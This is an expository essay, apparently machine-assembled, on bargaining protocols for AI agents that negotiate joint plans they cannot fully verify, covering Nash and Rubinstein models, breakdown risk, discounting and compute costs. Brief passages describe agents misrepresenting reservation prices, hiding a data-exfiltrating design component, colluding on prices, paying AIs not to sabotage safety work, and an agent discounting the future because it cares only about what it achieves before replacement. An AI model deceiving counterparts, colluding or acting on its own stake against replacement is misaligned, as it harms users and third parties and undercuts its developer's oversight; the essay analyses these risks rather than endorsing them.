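# Bargaining protocols for AI agents that negotiate joint plans they cannot fully verify

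## What AI agents bargain over and when a proposal cannot be checked

Bargaining is how parties who could gain from acting together decide what to do and how to share the gain. Game theorists have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly with buyers and sellers, firms and unions, or states in mind. AI agents have now begun to negotiate with each other too. These are programs built on AI models that pursue a task for a person or an organisation with little supervision. The best-known model of bargaining, in which two rational agents agree on the first offer, assumes that whoever receives an offer knows what it is worth. An AI agent negotiating with another company's agent may not know that.

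Suppose two agents, A and B, come from different developers and each controls a cluster of computer chips. If they pool the chips, they can complete a project worth 100 units of value, but neither can create anything alone. The project is a joint plan, a set of actions by both agents that creates value neither could create alone. An agent's disagreement payoff is what it gets if the talks fail, here 0 for both. The surplus is the value of the joint plan minus the two disagreement payoffs, here 100 units. If A could get 20 units by using its chips for something else, its disagreement payoff would be 20, and the surplus would be only 80 even though the plan would still create 100.

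How the agents reach a division depends on the protocol, meaning the rules on who may propose, answer and stop, and when an agreement binds. In many protocols one agent, the proposer, makes an offer and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. In a simpler protocol, both name a demand at the same time. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Demands of 50 and 50 are an equilibrium, because an agent that asked for more would get nothing and one that asked for less would get less. The same reasoning applies to 90 and 10, and to every other pair that adds up to exactly 100. Demands of 100 and 100 are also an equilibrium. Both agents get nothing, but neither can get more by changing only its own demand, because the other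 is still demanding all 100 units. So knowing that the agents will play an equilibrium of this game is not enough to predict who gets what.

The mathematician John Nash left the protocol aside in 1950 and asked which agreement a reasonable rule would pick. He set four conditions. The rule should waste nothing, and it should treat the agents alike when their positions are alike. Its choice should not depend on the scale one uses to measure either agent's payoffs, nor change when options it did not pick become unavailable. Only one rule satisfies all four, and it is now known as the Nash bargaining solution: choose the agreement that maximises

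(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where u_A and u_B are the agents' payoffs from the agreement and d_A and d_B their disagreement payoffs. If A gets x units and B the rest, the product is x(100 − x), which peaks at x = 50. With the outside use worth 20 to A, it becomes (x − 20)(100 − x) and peaks at 60. A keeps its 20, and the two split the other 80 evenly.

An agent's payoff is what its units are worth to it, which may differ from the number of units. Suppose B is cautious and values n units at √n, so the first few units are worth far more to it than the last few. The product of the payoffs is then x√(100 − x), which is largest when A gets 66.7 units and B gets 33.3. B gets almost 17 fewer units because it is cautious, which gives it a reason to hide its caution. Other rules divide the units differently. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each agent should get the same fraction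 of the highest payoff it could have had. With the cautious B, that rule gives A 61.8 units and B 38.2. The two rules rest on different conditions, and each answer is correct under its own rule's conditions.

### From used bicycles to the design of a successor

So far AI agents bargain mostly over small things. Clubic, a French technology site, notes that personal agents in the United States already haggle with customer services over their users' bills. In *Project Deal* (2026), staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Agents negotiate contracts mainly in research. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School studied more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, including some over employment contracts and leases.

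In October 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two anonymous people familiar with the company's thinking, that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. Anthropic declined to comment. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays the report, Anthropic wants to learn how lawyers represent a client while still respecting a fair outcome, and it is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The agents might negotiate prices, customer-service disputes and salary offers. The Insider, a Russian outlet, also lists refunds and other terms of employment. Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how much it should distrust the other agent without becoming paranoid. One idea is a signed document that states the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Realtid's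 *AI ska förhandla din lön* ("AI will negotiate your salary") compares to a power of attorney. The plans would address a gap that Anthropic described in April, when it wrote that no policy or legal framework yet existed for AI models that trade on people's behalf.

Clubic points out that Claude agents will meet rivals' agents more and more often. They might then have to negotiate how to divide tasks as well as money, such as who writes which part of a program and who pays for the computation. That would be much closer to A and B's joint plan than negotiating the price of a bicycle is, but the accounts of Anthropic's plans cover only purchases, bills and contracts.

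Researchers who study conflict between AI systems expect the stakes of bargaining to grow. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) lists several things AIs might bargain over: the allocation of compute among stakeholders, legal settlements, payment to AIs for their labour or for a commitment not to sabotage safety work, and the model spec (the document that sets out how an AI should behave) for a successor that several parties train jointly. His model leaves out private information and assumes that every commitment is credible. He grants that reality will be messier, but generally does not expect this to change which measures against conflict look most promising. He may be right about those measures, but how quickly two agents agree depends a great deal on what the responder can check.

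### What the responder cannot check

When agent A makes agent B an offer, B may be unable to check A's preferences, what the plan contains and would do, or whether A will carry out its part. An unverifiable proposal is one whose content or consequences the responder cannot fully check before answering. Strictly, then, doubts about the plan or A's performance make a proposal unverifiable, but doubts about A's preferences do not. For example, B can fully verify an offer of 30 units without knowing whether A would have offered 50.

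An agent can gain by lying about its preferences, for example by inflating its reservation price, the worst price it would accept before walking away. In a plan worth 100 units, A falsely tells B that another customer will pay 40 for its chips, so it cannot take less than 40. If B believes this and both agents apply Nash's rule, A gets 40 plus half of the remaining 60, for a total of 70 instead of the 50 it would have received by telling the truth. Game theorists call what only A knows here private information, and A's false statement about it a misrepresentation. The lie costs B 20 units, but B actually receives the other 30, which is better than no deal. The greater danger is that B lies too. If B invents an outside offer worth 70, the two claimed minimums add up to 110, so there appears to be nothing to share and the agents abandon a plan worth 100.

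An undisclosed side effect can leave B worse off than if it had walked away. Suppose the joint plan is now a system that both developers will run, and A proposes a design together with an even split of the 100 units. One component of the design sends the data of B's customers to A's developer, a loss of 100 units for B. B accepts its 50 units and ends at −50. If B puts the chance of such a component at q, the offer is worth 50 − 100q to it, and B should accept only when q is below one half. A test run or a partial reading of the code would give B a signal, which is imperfect evidence that raises or lowers q without making B certain. A may not have lied, because in a large design it may have missed the side effect too.

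The promise to act next year differs from both. Say the project brings in 120 units, B must spend 20 at the start, and A will collect the proceeds and has promised to pay B 70 next year, which covers B's 20 and half of the remaining 100. Knowing A's preferences exactly and reading every line of the plan would not protect B, because next year A will hold the 120 units and will do better by keeping them unless something compels it to pay. If B puts the chance of payment at p, the deal is worth 70p − 20, so B should accept if p is above two in seven, or about 29%. Inspection cannot make B certain of payment, because the payment has not happened yet. B would be helped by a commitment, which is a restriction that A places on its own later behaviour and can prove to B, such as a deposit with a third party they both trust.

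These problems differ in how much a perfect lie detector would help B. It would expose the invented customer at once. For the design, it would reveal only what A knows about the side effect, which may be nothing. For the promise, it would reveal what A intends today, but A may change its mind, or A's developer may have replaced it with a newer model by next year. The problems do overlap in places, because knowledge of preferences can be a signal about content. If B learned that A's developer sells customer data, for example, it would search the design harder. Still, the political scientist James Fearon found a similar distinction useful in 1995 for explaining wars that both sides would rather have settled. He attributed them partly to private information and partly to the inability to commit.

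The signed document that Anthropic is reportedly considering seems likely to help only modestly with these problems. B would learn from it who sent A and what A has authority to agree to, which removes one way for a promise to fail. Clubic notes that French law already bars a person who holds such a mandate from acting outside its terms, though an AI agent is not a person. The document would not reveal a hidden side effect, and it would not help much with reservation prices, because a user who had written down a true minimum would be unlikely to want the other side to read it.

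### One developer or two

All of this would be easier if A and B came from the same developer. The developer could put both agents through the same tests, let each read the other's logs and, if it runs both, make the transfer that A had promised. It would also know how it trained them, which would give it a fair idea of each agent's goals. Competing developers, however, have commercial and security reasons to keep their training data and their models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) private. B can then observe A only from the outside, and A's developer can alter A without telling anyone.

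Separate development also creates a problem that checking the facts would not solve. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that a system usually performs well against counterparts similar to those it met in training, but that a counterpart from another developer is not guaranteed to be similar. The two systems may have learned different rules for what counts as an acceptable deal. In the earlier example with the cautious B, A demands 66.7 units if it follows Nash's rule, and B demands 38.2 if it follows Kalai and Smorodinsky's. These demands add up to 104.9, so if both hold firm there is no agreement, even though neither agent has lied and both know everything.

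Torges argues that an agent may have a standing commitment to reject unfair offers, even when failure leaves it with nothing, because agents with such a commitment are harder to exploit. Training could select for this commitment, or a model could learn it from the human examples it imitates. He adds that two systems may start from different beliefs about each other, depending on the opponents each met in training or even on the random numbers from which training began. One then thinks its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff.

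Torges's evidence comes from studies of people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Western university students usually offered between 42% and 48% on average, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies of play between cultures found that people cooperated less with members of other cultures than with members of their own. Torges considers those between-culture studies weak evidence because distrust of strangers would also explain their results. It is also unclear how far the analogy applies to language models. Their developers use much of the same text, so the models may bargain more alike than people from two different societies would. Torges acknowledges this possibility but points out that even a single training procedure can produce incompatible rules.

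Agents from the same developer can still have different interests. Claude models represented both the buyer and the seller in every Project Deal sale, yet a seller still had a reason not to reveal the lowest acceptable price. Agents that agree too easily can also hurt people outside the deal. In July, France's competition authority reported that several companies feared collusion if agents came to negotiate prices among themselves.

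Torges describes two broad ways for developers to avoid failures between their systems. They can make the systems compatible, probably by agreeing on features of training, since nobody can directly set the rules and beliefs inside a trained model. Or they can build one joint system, so that their AIs don't bargain with each other. He thinks human developers are better placed to reach such an agreement now than their more capable successors would be later, because they cannot yet tell which arrangement would favour whom. They would still have to agree on what the joint system should do and who owns how much of it, and neither developer could fully check the consequences of that joint plan.

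## Alternating offers with a risk of breakdown

When A and B name their demands at the same time, every division of the 100 units is an equilibrium. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a protocol with only one equilibrium. Two agents take turns making offers and lose something each time they wait, and in equilibrium the responder accepts the first offer.

### How the game runs

A proposes a division of the 100 units, and B accepts or rejects it. If B accepts, the game ends and both agents collect their shares. If B rejects, B makes the next offer one round later, and A accepts or rejects that. They keep swapping roles until one of them accepts. There is no last round, and a rejected offer does not bind the agent that made it. If they never agree, both get nothing.

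Rubinstein's agents want to agree soon because they are impatient. Each round of delay multiplies a payoff by the agent's discount factor, d1 for A and d2 for B. At a discount factor of 0.95, for example, 50 units in the next round are worth 47.5 now. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared this with a version in which the agents worry that the talks will collapse. After each rejection, bargaining ends for good with probability p, the breakdown risk, and both agents get their disagreement payoffs, here 0. The next round takes place with probability 1 − p. An agent that faces both pressures multiplies next round's payoff by

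b1 = d1(1 − p) for A, and b2 = d2(1 − p) for B.

A might threaten to reject any offer below 90 units. Suppose p is 0.1 and neither agent discounts. If B believes the threat, the best it can do is take 10 units. But if B rejects A's proposal and offers 85, A would accept, because by waiting it could get at most its 90 units with probability 0.9, which is worth 81. The threat is therefore not credible. Game theorists rule out such threats by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

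To find one, let x be the fraction A keeps when it proposes and y the fraction B keeps when B proposes. A should leave B exactly what B could get by waiting. If A left it less, B would reject, and if A left it more, A would be giving units away. The same goes for B when it proposes. This gives two conditions:

1 − x = b2·y (B is indifferent between accepting and waiting)

1 − y = b1·x (A is indifferent between accepting and waiting)

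The second condition says that y = 1 − b1·x. Putting this into the first gives 1 − x = b2 − b1·b2·x, and therefore

x = (1 − b2) / (1 − b1·b2).

With p = 0.1 and no discounting, b1 and b2 are both 0.9, and x is 0.1/0.19. A gets about 52.6 units and B gets 47.4. B can't do better by rejecting, because it would then have a 90% chance of becoming the proposer and keeping 52.6 units, which has the same expected value of 47.4. A gets about five units more than B because it proposes first, and this advantage grows with the breakdown risk. The first proposer would get only 50.3 units at p = 0.01 but 66.7 at p = 0.5. At p = 1 the first offer is also the last, so B gains nothing by rejecting and A keeps everything. If one agent is more patient than the other, the formula gives it a larger share.

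### Why there is only one equilibrium

The two conditions describe agents that make the same offers in every round, whatever happened before. Agents could also react to the past; for example, B might hold out for more because A gave in earlier. Avner Shaked and John Sutton published a short proof in 1984 that such strategies do not support any other division. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give the proof in a general form, but it is easiest to follow when both agents have the same multiplier b.

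Let M be the most that a proposer gets in any equilibrium, and m the least. A responder that rejects becomes the next proposer and can then get at most M, which is worth bM now. It will therefore accept anything above bM, so the proposer never has to settle for less than 100 − bM. The responder can also count on at least m in the next round. It will not accept less than bm, so the proposer never gets more than 100 − bm. In symbols,

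m ≥ 100 − bM and M ≤ 100 − bm.

Together these imply that M − m is at most b(M − m). Since b is below 1, M and m must be equal, so every equilibrium gives the proposer 100/(1 + b). With b = 0.9, for example, M cannot exceed 100, so m is at least 10. Then M is at most 91, so m is at least 18.1, and M is therefore at most 83.7. Repeating these steps makes both bounds converge to 52.6.

A has no reason to provoke a rejection. If it asked for more than 52.6 units and B refused, the talks would continue with probability 0.9 and B would then offer A 47.4, giving A an expected 42.6. Every rejection destroys a tenth of the plan's expected value, and a proposer can keep that tenth by offering the responder what it would expect from refusing. B accepts 47.4 in equilibrium even though refusing would be just as good for it. If B sometimes rejected 47.4, A would do better to offer 47.5, and better still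 to offer 47.45. A would then have no best offer, so B cannot behave that way in equilibrium.

### Short rounds and Nash's rule

Suppose the risk of breakdown depends on elapsed time, and the talks have a 10% chance of collapsing in any hour. If each round lasts an hour, the first proposer gets 52.6 units. If each round lasts a minute, the risk per round falls to about 0.18% and the first proposer gets 50.04. AI agents can exchange offers in seconds, so it should hardly matter which of them starts, provided the risk grows with time and not with the number of rejections.

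As rounds get very short, the agreed division approaches the one Nash's rule selects, as Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed for both of their versions. The example of the cautious B, which values n units at √n, shows why. At p = 0.1, A would keep 70.1 units as proposer and get 63.1 as responder. Both divisions have a Nash product of about 383, because moving from A's proposal to B's multiplies A's payoff by 0.9 and divides B's by 0.9. Two different divisions with the same product must lie on either side of the one where the product peaks. As p shrinks, they move towards each other. A's shares are 67.0 and 66.3 at p = 0.01, and in the limit both reach Nash's 66.7.

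So Nash's four abstract conditions and a concrete exchange of offers lead to the same agreement, provided the right payoffs go into the Nash product. The payoffs must reflect the agents' attitudes to risk if fear of breakdown drives them, and their attitudes to delay if impatience does. These attitudes can differ, since an agent may be willing to gamble but still hate waiting.

### What the agents get without a deal

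Nash's rule gave A 60 units when its chips had another use worth 20. Whether A gets 60 depends on when it can collect the 20. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues distinguish between the payoffs an agent receives if chance ends the talks, if it chooses to leave, and while the talks continue.

If A collects the 20 when chance ends the talks, it loses less from a breakdown and gets 60. Suppose instead that chance never ends the talks, delay costs both agents equally, and A can leave for the 20 after rejecting an offer. A can expect about 50 by staying, so it would never leave for 20. B knows this, and the two split the 100 units evenly, as if A had no outside option. An outside option matters only when it is worth more than the agent would get by bargaining. If A's were worth 60, B would have to give A exactly 60 to stop it from leaving.

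The chips could also earn money while the agents talk and stop earning when the joint plan begins. If those earnings would be worth 20 to A when talks never end, and delay is the only pressure to agree, A again gets 60 because it loses less by waiting. The table gives A's share when rounds are very short, B's fallback is 0 and the agents are equally patient. The first row assumes that the risk of breakdown is the only pressure to agree, and the other two rows assume that delay is the only pressure.

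| When A collects its fallback | Fallback worth 20 | Fallback worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| When chance ends the talks | 60 | 80 |
| When A chooses to leave | 50 | 60 |
| While the talks continue | 60 | 80 |

Agents usually face a risk of breakdown and are also impatient. Let λ be the rate at which talks break down and r an agent's discount rate, and suppose the agents earn nothing while they wait. A breakdown payoff then counts in Nash's product at only λ/(λ + r) of its value. When the two rates are equal, A's 20 counts as 10 and A gets 55. A developer that only tells its agent to "use Nash's rule" therefore hasn't specified how much weight to give breakdown payoffs, which can make a difference of ten units in this example.

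Small changes in the protocol can also bring back the problem of many equilibria. Shaked found this in 1987 for agents that can leave right after the *other* side has refused an offer, a case the survey associates with deals that traders close quickly over the telephone. A trader can then present an offer as final, and the other side believes it in some equilibria but not in others. An AI agent that can close a connection as soon as its offer is refused is in much the same position. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, found that there can also be several equilibria when the agents' own actions determine what they earn while they disagree. A and B would be in that situation if each could slow down the other's chips during the negotiation.

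### What immediate agreement depends on

The argument for agreement on the first offer is that A works out what B could get by waiting and offers that much. B recognises that the offer is good enough and accepts. This argument depends on five premises.

Preferences have to be common knowledge, meaning that A knows B's payoffs, B knows that A knows them, and so on. Otherwise A cannot work out the smallest offer that B will accept. At p = 0.1, a B that receives nothing on breakdown accepts 47.4 units, but a B that receives 20 needs 57.9. If A cannot tell which B it faces, it must either risk a rejection or make the higher offer, which might give B 10.5 units more than necessary, and A may well prefer to risk the rejection.

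B also has to observe the offer fully. It accepts an offer of 47.4 units because it can distinguish it from an offer of 40. With an imperfect signal, it could accept a bad offer or reject a good one.

The agents have to carry out what they agree to, whereas players in Rubinstein's game receive their payoffs once an offer is accepted. In that game, B never has to value an offer less because A might not deliver, as it did with the promise to pay next year. A could promise more to make up for the chance that it won't deliver, but a larger promise also gives A more reason to break it.

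The agents must be able to divide the surplus as finely as they like. If A and B can divide it only into whole units and b is above 0.99, any split can be an equilibrium. Suppose both agents expect B to get 30. If A offers 29, B rejects, because the 30 it expects in the next round is worth more than 29.7 now. The same argument works for every other number up to 100. Binmore and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice, since they think people usually measure money more finely than their own impatience. I would check that judgement before applying it to software, because agents that trade offers every second lose very little per round, while the thing they divide may come in whole servers.

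Finally, neither agent can have committed itself beforehand. If A could prove that it will never accept less than 70, B's best reply would be to take 30. If B had proved first that it would never accept less than 60, A would have to settle for 40. The split would then depend on who commits and when. The survey leaves out such commitments because of the economist Thomas Schelling's doubt that people can really make them. It also describes a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford in which both sides stake out positions before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Sometimes neither backs down and they reach no agreement. Increasing the loss from backing down does not necessarily make this outcome rarer.

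The theory's prediction of a single division also assumes that exactly two agents bargain. In Shaked's example, three players take turns proposing, and any division can be an equilibrium outcome as long as a one-round delay reduces the value of a payoff by no more than half. If a player proposes more for itself than the expected division allows, at least one of the others is offered less than half of the surplus. That player rejects the offer because everyone now expects that player to receive the whole surplus in the next round. The first offer is still accepted in these equilibria, but the theory no longer predicts what it will be.

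The other condition concerns the form of the loss. Running a language model adds a fixed cost for every message, whatever the deal is worth. When a fixed cost is the only pressure and is equal for both agents, there are many equilibria, and if the cost is at most a third of the surplus, some of them include rejected offers. When the costs differ even slightly, the only equilibrium is extreme. If each round costs A one unit and B two, A gets all 100 units. If each round costs A two units and B one, A gets only 1. Adding a 10% breakdown risk makes the results much less extreme, and A gets 58.4 units in the first case and 48.4 in the second.

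### When backing down is costly

Even when agents have full information and are perfectly rational, bargaining may not produce Nash's division or guarantee a quick deal. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023, *Review of Economic Studies*) follows Schelling's idea that bargainers compete to make their demands hard to abandon. In each round of the model, A and B announce demands at the same time. If the demands fit within the 100 units, each agent gets what it asked for. If they overlap, each agent decides whether to stick or concede. An agent that concedes takes what the other's demand leaves and pays a cost that grows with the size of the overlap. If both stick, they make new demands in the next round, and discounting shrinks their payoffs.

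An agent's ability to hold firm depends here on what the other one asks for. Suppose the discount factors are 0.95, each unit of overlap costs 5 units, A demands 100 and B demands 0. B can do better by asking for half a unit. If A concedes, it gets 99.5 minus a cost of 2.5, which leaves 97. If it holds firm, it can get at most 95 in the next round. Because A has demanded everything, B would end up with −2.5 if it conceded. So B holds firm, and A concedes the half unit.

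Which agreements are possible depends on how the agents handle multiple equilibria. Dutta first considers bargainers who know each other well and never follow a course when their own strategies contain another that both would prefer. These bargainers agree immediately. In the example, A gets between 45.5 and 54.5 units, and if the cost of conceding rises to 50 per unit for both agents, the range narrows to between 49.5 and 50.5. In the limit, the only division left is the one selected by Ehud Kalai's 1977 rule, which gives the agents payoffs in a fixed ratio and differs from the rule he proposed with Smorodinsky in 1975. In Dutta's model, the ratio favours the agent that is more patient and the agent for which conceding is more costly. If conceding costs A twice as much as it costs B and they are otherwise alike, A gets 66.7 units.

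The splits under Kalai's rule and Nash's can differ substantially. In an example Dutta takes from Kalai, two people divide 100 chips, which one can cash for three dollars each and the other for one dollar each. Nash's rule gives each person 50 chips. Kalai's, with an equal ratio, gives 25 chips to the first and 75 to the second, so both get 75 dollars. A and B would often be in this position, because the same hour of compute is likely to be worth more to one developer than to the other.

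Dutta finds delay between strangers, whose choices depend only on the round number and the current demands. They may make incompatible demands for several rounds before they settle. In the example, if they are going to split the units evenly after three failed rounds, each must demand at least 60.0 in the first round, 56.8 in the second and 53.5 in the third. If one agent demanded less than these minimums, the other would gain by asking for slightly less than planned and forcing a concession. The falling minimums resemble the gradual softening in real negotiations, but the demands themselves need not fall gradually. In the equilibrium that Dutta constructs in his proof, both agents demand everything until the round in which they agree.

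The agents lost 14% of the plan's value over the three rounds, even though they knew from the start how the talks would end. Dutta, borrowing a phrase from József Sákovics, calls such delay "wholly ritualistic" and expects it where bargainers follow a norm that serves them badly in that case. The longest possible delay also grows with the cost of conceding. By his formula, it is 24 rounds in the example when conceding costs 5 per unit and 63 rounds when it costs 50. Torges worries that training may teach agents from different developers incompatible rules, which could easily make them strangers in this sense.

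It is less clear that AI agents would face concession costs. Dutta's examples are politicians who answer to voters, union officials who may lose their jobs and people who lose face. A language model faces no such costs unless somebody imposes them, for instance by requiring the agent to get its user's approval before it retreats from a stated demand. The model also assumes that an agent incurs a cost only for conceding within a round and can lower its demand in the next round without one. Dutta defends this with the Arctic negotiations between Canada and the United States in the 1980s, in which Canada's public claim to sovereignty left it little room to compromise until the two countries sidestepped the issue in a later round. The assumption seems plausible for a public that follows the headlines, but a user who can read the complete log of a negotiation would notice retreats between rounds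 as well as within them.

### Who would end the talks

In the standard model, the risk of breakdown is external and neither agent can change it. Some risks between AI agents would be like that. For example, another customer might rent B's chips, or the opportunity that made the joint plan valuable might pass. Other risks would come from the agents' own conduct. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each player chooses how tough to be, and greater toughness brings a risk of breakdown. Two similar players still divide the surplus evenly, and a player that is more averse to risk gets less. The players then set p through their bargaining, so p cannot also be a fixed constraint on how they bargain.

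The developers could instead ask a platform to set the risk, for example by drawing a random number after each rejection and closing the session if the number is low. They might not agree on the rule, because it affects how much each side gets. If A receives 20 units on breakdown and B receives nothing, A gets 60 units when fear of breakdown is the main pressure and 50 when impatience is, so the choice of rule shifts 10 units between them. A fixed limit on the number of offers would be worse. If the agents lose nothing by waiting before the limit, whoever makes the last permitted offer can demand everything, and the other agent has to concede this from the start.

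Making the breakdown last is harder. After the platform closes the session, the joint plan is still worth 100 units, so both agents would gain by opening a new session. This undermines the rule just as the prospect of 85 units undermined A's threat to reject anything below 90. If the developers restarted nine out of ten failed negotiations, a nominal breakdown risk of 10% would really be 1%. If they always restarted them and nobody discounted, b would equal 1, the formula for A's share would become 0/0, and neither agent would have a reason to agree today. The problem is worse with software agents because a developer can launch a new copy of its agent that has no record of the breakdown.

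A platform could enforce the ending if it controlled something that both sides need. For example, it might hold the access keys to the chips and rent the chips to other customers once the talks had failed. But then A and B's developers would be making a binding commitment before bargaining begins, and the theory assumes that the agents cannot bind themselves to their own demands. One kind of commitment could be available without the other, because a neutral platform may be willing to enforce a random ending but not A's demand for 70 units, though someone would have to build the platform that way.

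The developers would also have to choose how large the breakdown risk p should be. In Rubinstein's equilibrium the risk destroys no surplus, because the first offer is accepted and the platform never draws a number. But if B rejects three offers because it can't check what is in them, a 10% risk after each rejection destroys about 27 of the 100 units in expectation, which is a reason to keep p small. However, if p is below 1% and the agents can divide the surplus only into whole units, any split can again be an equilibrium between patient agents.

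## Agents with different discount rates

In the basic game of alternating offers, the more patient agent gets the larger share because it loses less by waiting. Suppose A discounts the future at 1% a year and B at 10%, so that 100 units due in a year are worth about 99 to A today and 90.5 to B. If impatience is their only reason to settle and the rounds are very short, A gets about 91 of the 100 units. It is less clear where an AI agent's discount rate would come from, or whether it would have a stable one.

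### Where an agent's impatience comes from

The simplest source of an agent's discount rate is its principal, the person or company it works for. If B's developer loses customers every month until the joint plan starts, B should value a late agreement less. A deadline is harder to classify. If B's developer can't use the plan after 30 June, A loses its share too, so missing the deadline is a breakdown that leaves both agents without an agreement. A discount rate only reduces what one agent gets from a late agreement.

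An agent may also fail to act on a deadline it knows about. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiated a job offer within four to six minutes, and each message used up as much time as a person would need to speak it. Agents told the limit only at the start reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, while those shown a countdown at every turn reached 97. When the limit was a number of turns, they agreed at least 98% of the time, so they could evidently bargain. But a principal who needs a deal by noon can't assume its agent will settle more readily as noon approaches.

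Replacement is another possible source. If A's developer has a 10% chance each year of replacing A with a newer model, and A cares only about what it achieves before it is replaced, A will discount the future by at least 10% a year. Its developer probably wouldn't want this, since the developer will still benefit from the plan after A is replaced. If the newer model can't take over the talks, replacement also increases the risk of breakdown for both sides.

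Finally, a model may pick up a time preference in training. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard questionnaire that asks them to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. A payment loses half its value at a delay of about 77 days at the rate typical of people, and at more than 200 days for the models. But the preference was unstable. Step-by-step reasoning made a small model less patient and a larger one more patient. In the choice experiments in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not fit consistent discounting.

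*Utility Engineering* (2025) found more orderly choices in larger models, after excluding models with inconsistent answers. The larger models' choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, better than the exponential curve that a constant discount rate produces. The models may partly be imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model, asked to explain its choice, answered that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a rate common among people. This explanation may not describe how the model chose, but if it does, the rate is a poor guide to what the principal loses by waiting.

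A developer can avoid some of this by stating the discount factor in the agent's instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), an experiment on supply contracts, states it and distinguishes the agent's discount per round from the value its principal loses over real time. The two can differ greatly, because a round takes seconds while human review and approval may take much longer. If a developer writes "0.9 per round" and rounds take ten seconds, the agent bargains as if the plan lost almost half its value every minute.

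### How breakdown risk changes the division

Let rA and rB be the two discount rates and h the breakdown rate, written λ earlier, all per year. If a round lasts t years, each agent multiplies next round's payoff by

b1 = e^(−(rA + h)t) for A, and b2 = e^(−(rB + h)t) for B.

As the first proposer, A gets the fraction (1 − b2)/(1 − b1·b2). When t is very small, 1 − b2 is close to (rB + h)t, and 1 − b1·b2 is close to (rA + rB + 2h)t. The t cancels, which leaves

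A's share = (rB + h) / (rA + rB + 2h).

Each agent's share is thus the *other* agent's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. In the table, rA = 0.01, rB = 0.10, and both agents get nothing if negotiations break down.

| Breakdown rate h | Chance of breakdown within a year | A's units | B's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 84.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 64.5 | 35.5 |
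| 0.5 | 39% | 54.1 | 45.9 |
| 5 | 99% | 50.4 | 49.6 |

Without breakdown risk, delay reduces the value of a deal ten times as fast for B as for A. At h = 0.5, B's rate is 0.60 and A's is 0.51, so B loses value only about a sixth faster and the division is nearly even. If a platform set the breakdown risk, B's developer would want it high and A's would want it low.

With h = 0, only the ratio of the discount rates matters. Rates of 0.0001 and 0.001 would also give A 91 units, even though neither agent would lose anything noticeable over an afternoon of talks. I doubt this result matters much for AI agents that finish negotiating within hours. At the 10% risk of collapse per hour used earlier, h is about 920 per year, and A gets 50.002 units. Even with no such risk, B would lose only about 0.000002 units by waiting for another one-minute round. If the agents can't divide the plan that finely,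 any split can again be an equilibrium.

Patience seems to help people when they bargain. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices. But people also care about fairness. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and could explain the results only by allowing for a tendency to refuse inequitable offers. People with this tendency would likely refuse an offer of nine units out of 100, and language models may have learned the same tendency from human text.

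The table changes if the agents have different fallbacks. Suppose a breakdown would leave A with 20 units and B with nothing. A's 20 again counts for only h/(h + rA) of its value, and in the model of Binmore and colleagues the agents divide what remains by the share formula. At h = 0.5, the 20 counts as 19.6, and A gets that plus 54% of the other 80.4, or 63.1 units. If B has the 20 instead, it counts as only 16.7 because B is less patient, and A gets 45.0. At h = 0 the talks never break down, so A gets 91 either way. As breakdown risk rises, the split therefore depends less on patience and more on fallbacks. A higher risk would help an impatient agent most if that agent could also use its chips elsewhere.

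### When one agent computes more cheaply

A discount rate is the wrong way to describe a fixed computing cost per round. If that is the only loss from waiting, and A loses one unit per round while B loses two, A gets all 100 units. To see why, suppose A gets 50 units when B proposes. When A proposes, it can ask for 52, because B would lose two units by waiting for the next round. But if A can get 52 by waiting a round and losing one unit, it will reject anything below 51 from B. A can then ask for 53 when it proposes, and each repetition adds one unit to A's share until A has all 100.

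Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, proved that the first proposer takes everything if each round of bargaining costs it less than it costs the other agent, however small the difference. If agent A proposed first, and each round cost A's developer ten cents and B's developer twenty, A would take all of a plan worth $100,000.

That prediction seems much too strong, and it disappears once the agents have another reason to settle. Let kA and kB be what the agents spend on computation per year of bargaining, measured in units of the plan. With short rounds, the same indifference conditions as before give

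A's units = (100(rB + h) + kB − kA) / (rA + rB + 2h),

as long as the result lies between 0 and 100. If only breakdown risk and computing costs matter, this becomes 50 + (kB − kA)/(2h). The talks would last 1/h years on average if nobody ever agreed, so A gains half of the extra amount that B would spend over that time. In the example with ten and twenty cents, suppose the risk is one in 10,000 per round. B would spend about 1,000 dollars more than A before a breakdown, so A gains about 500 dollars and gets 50.5 units instead of 100.

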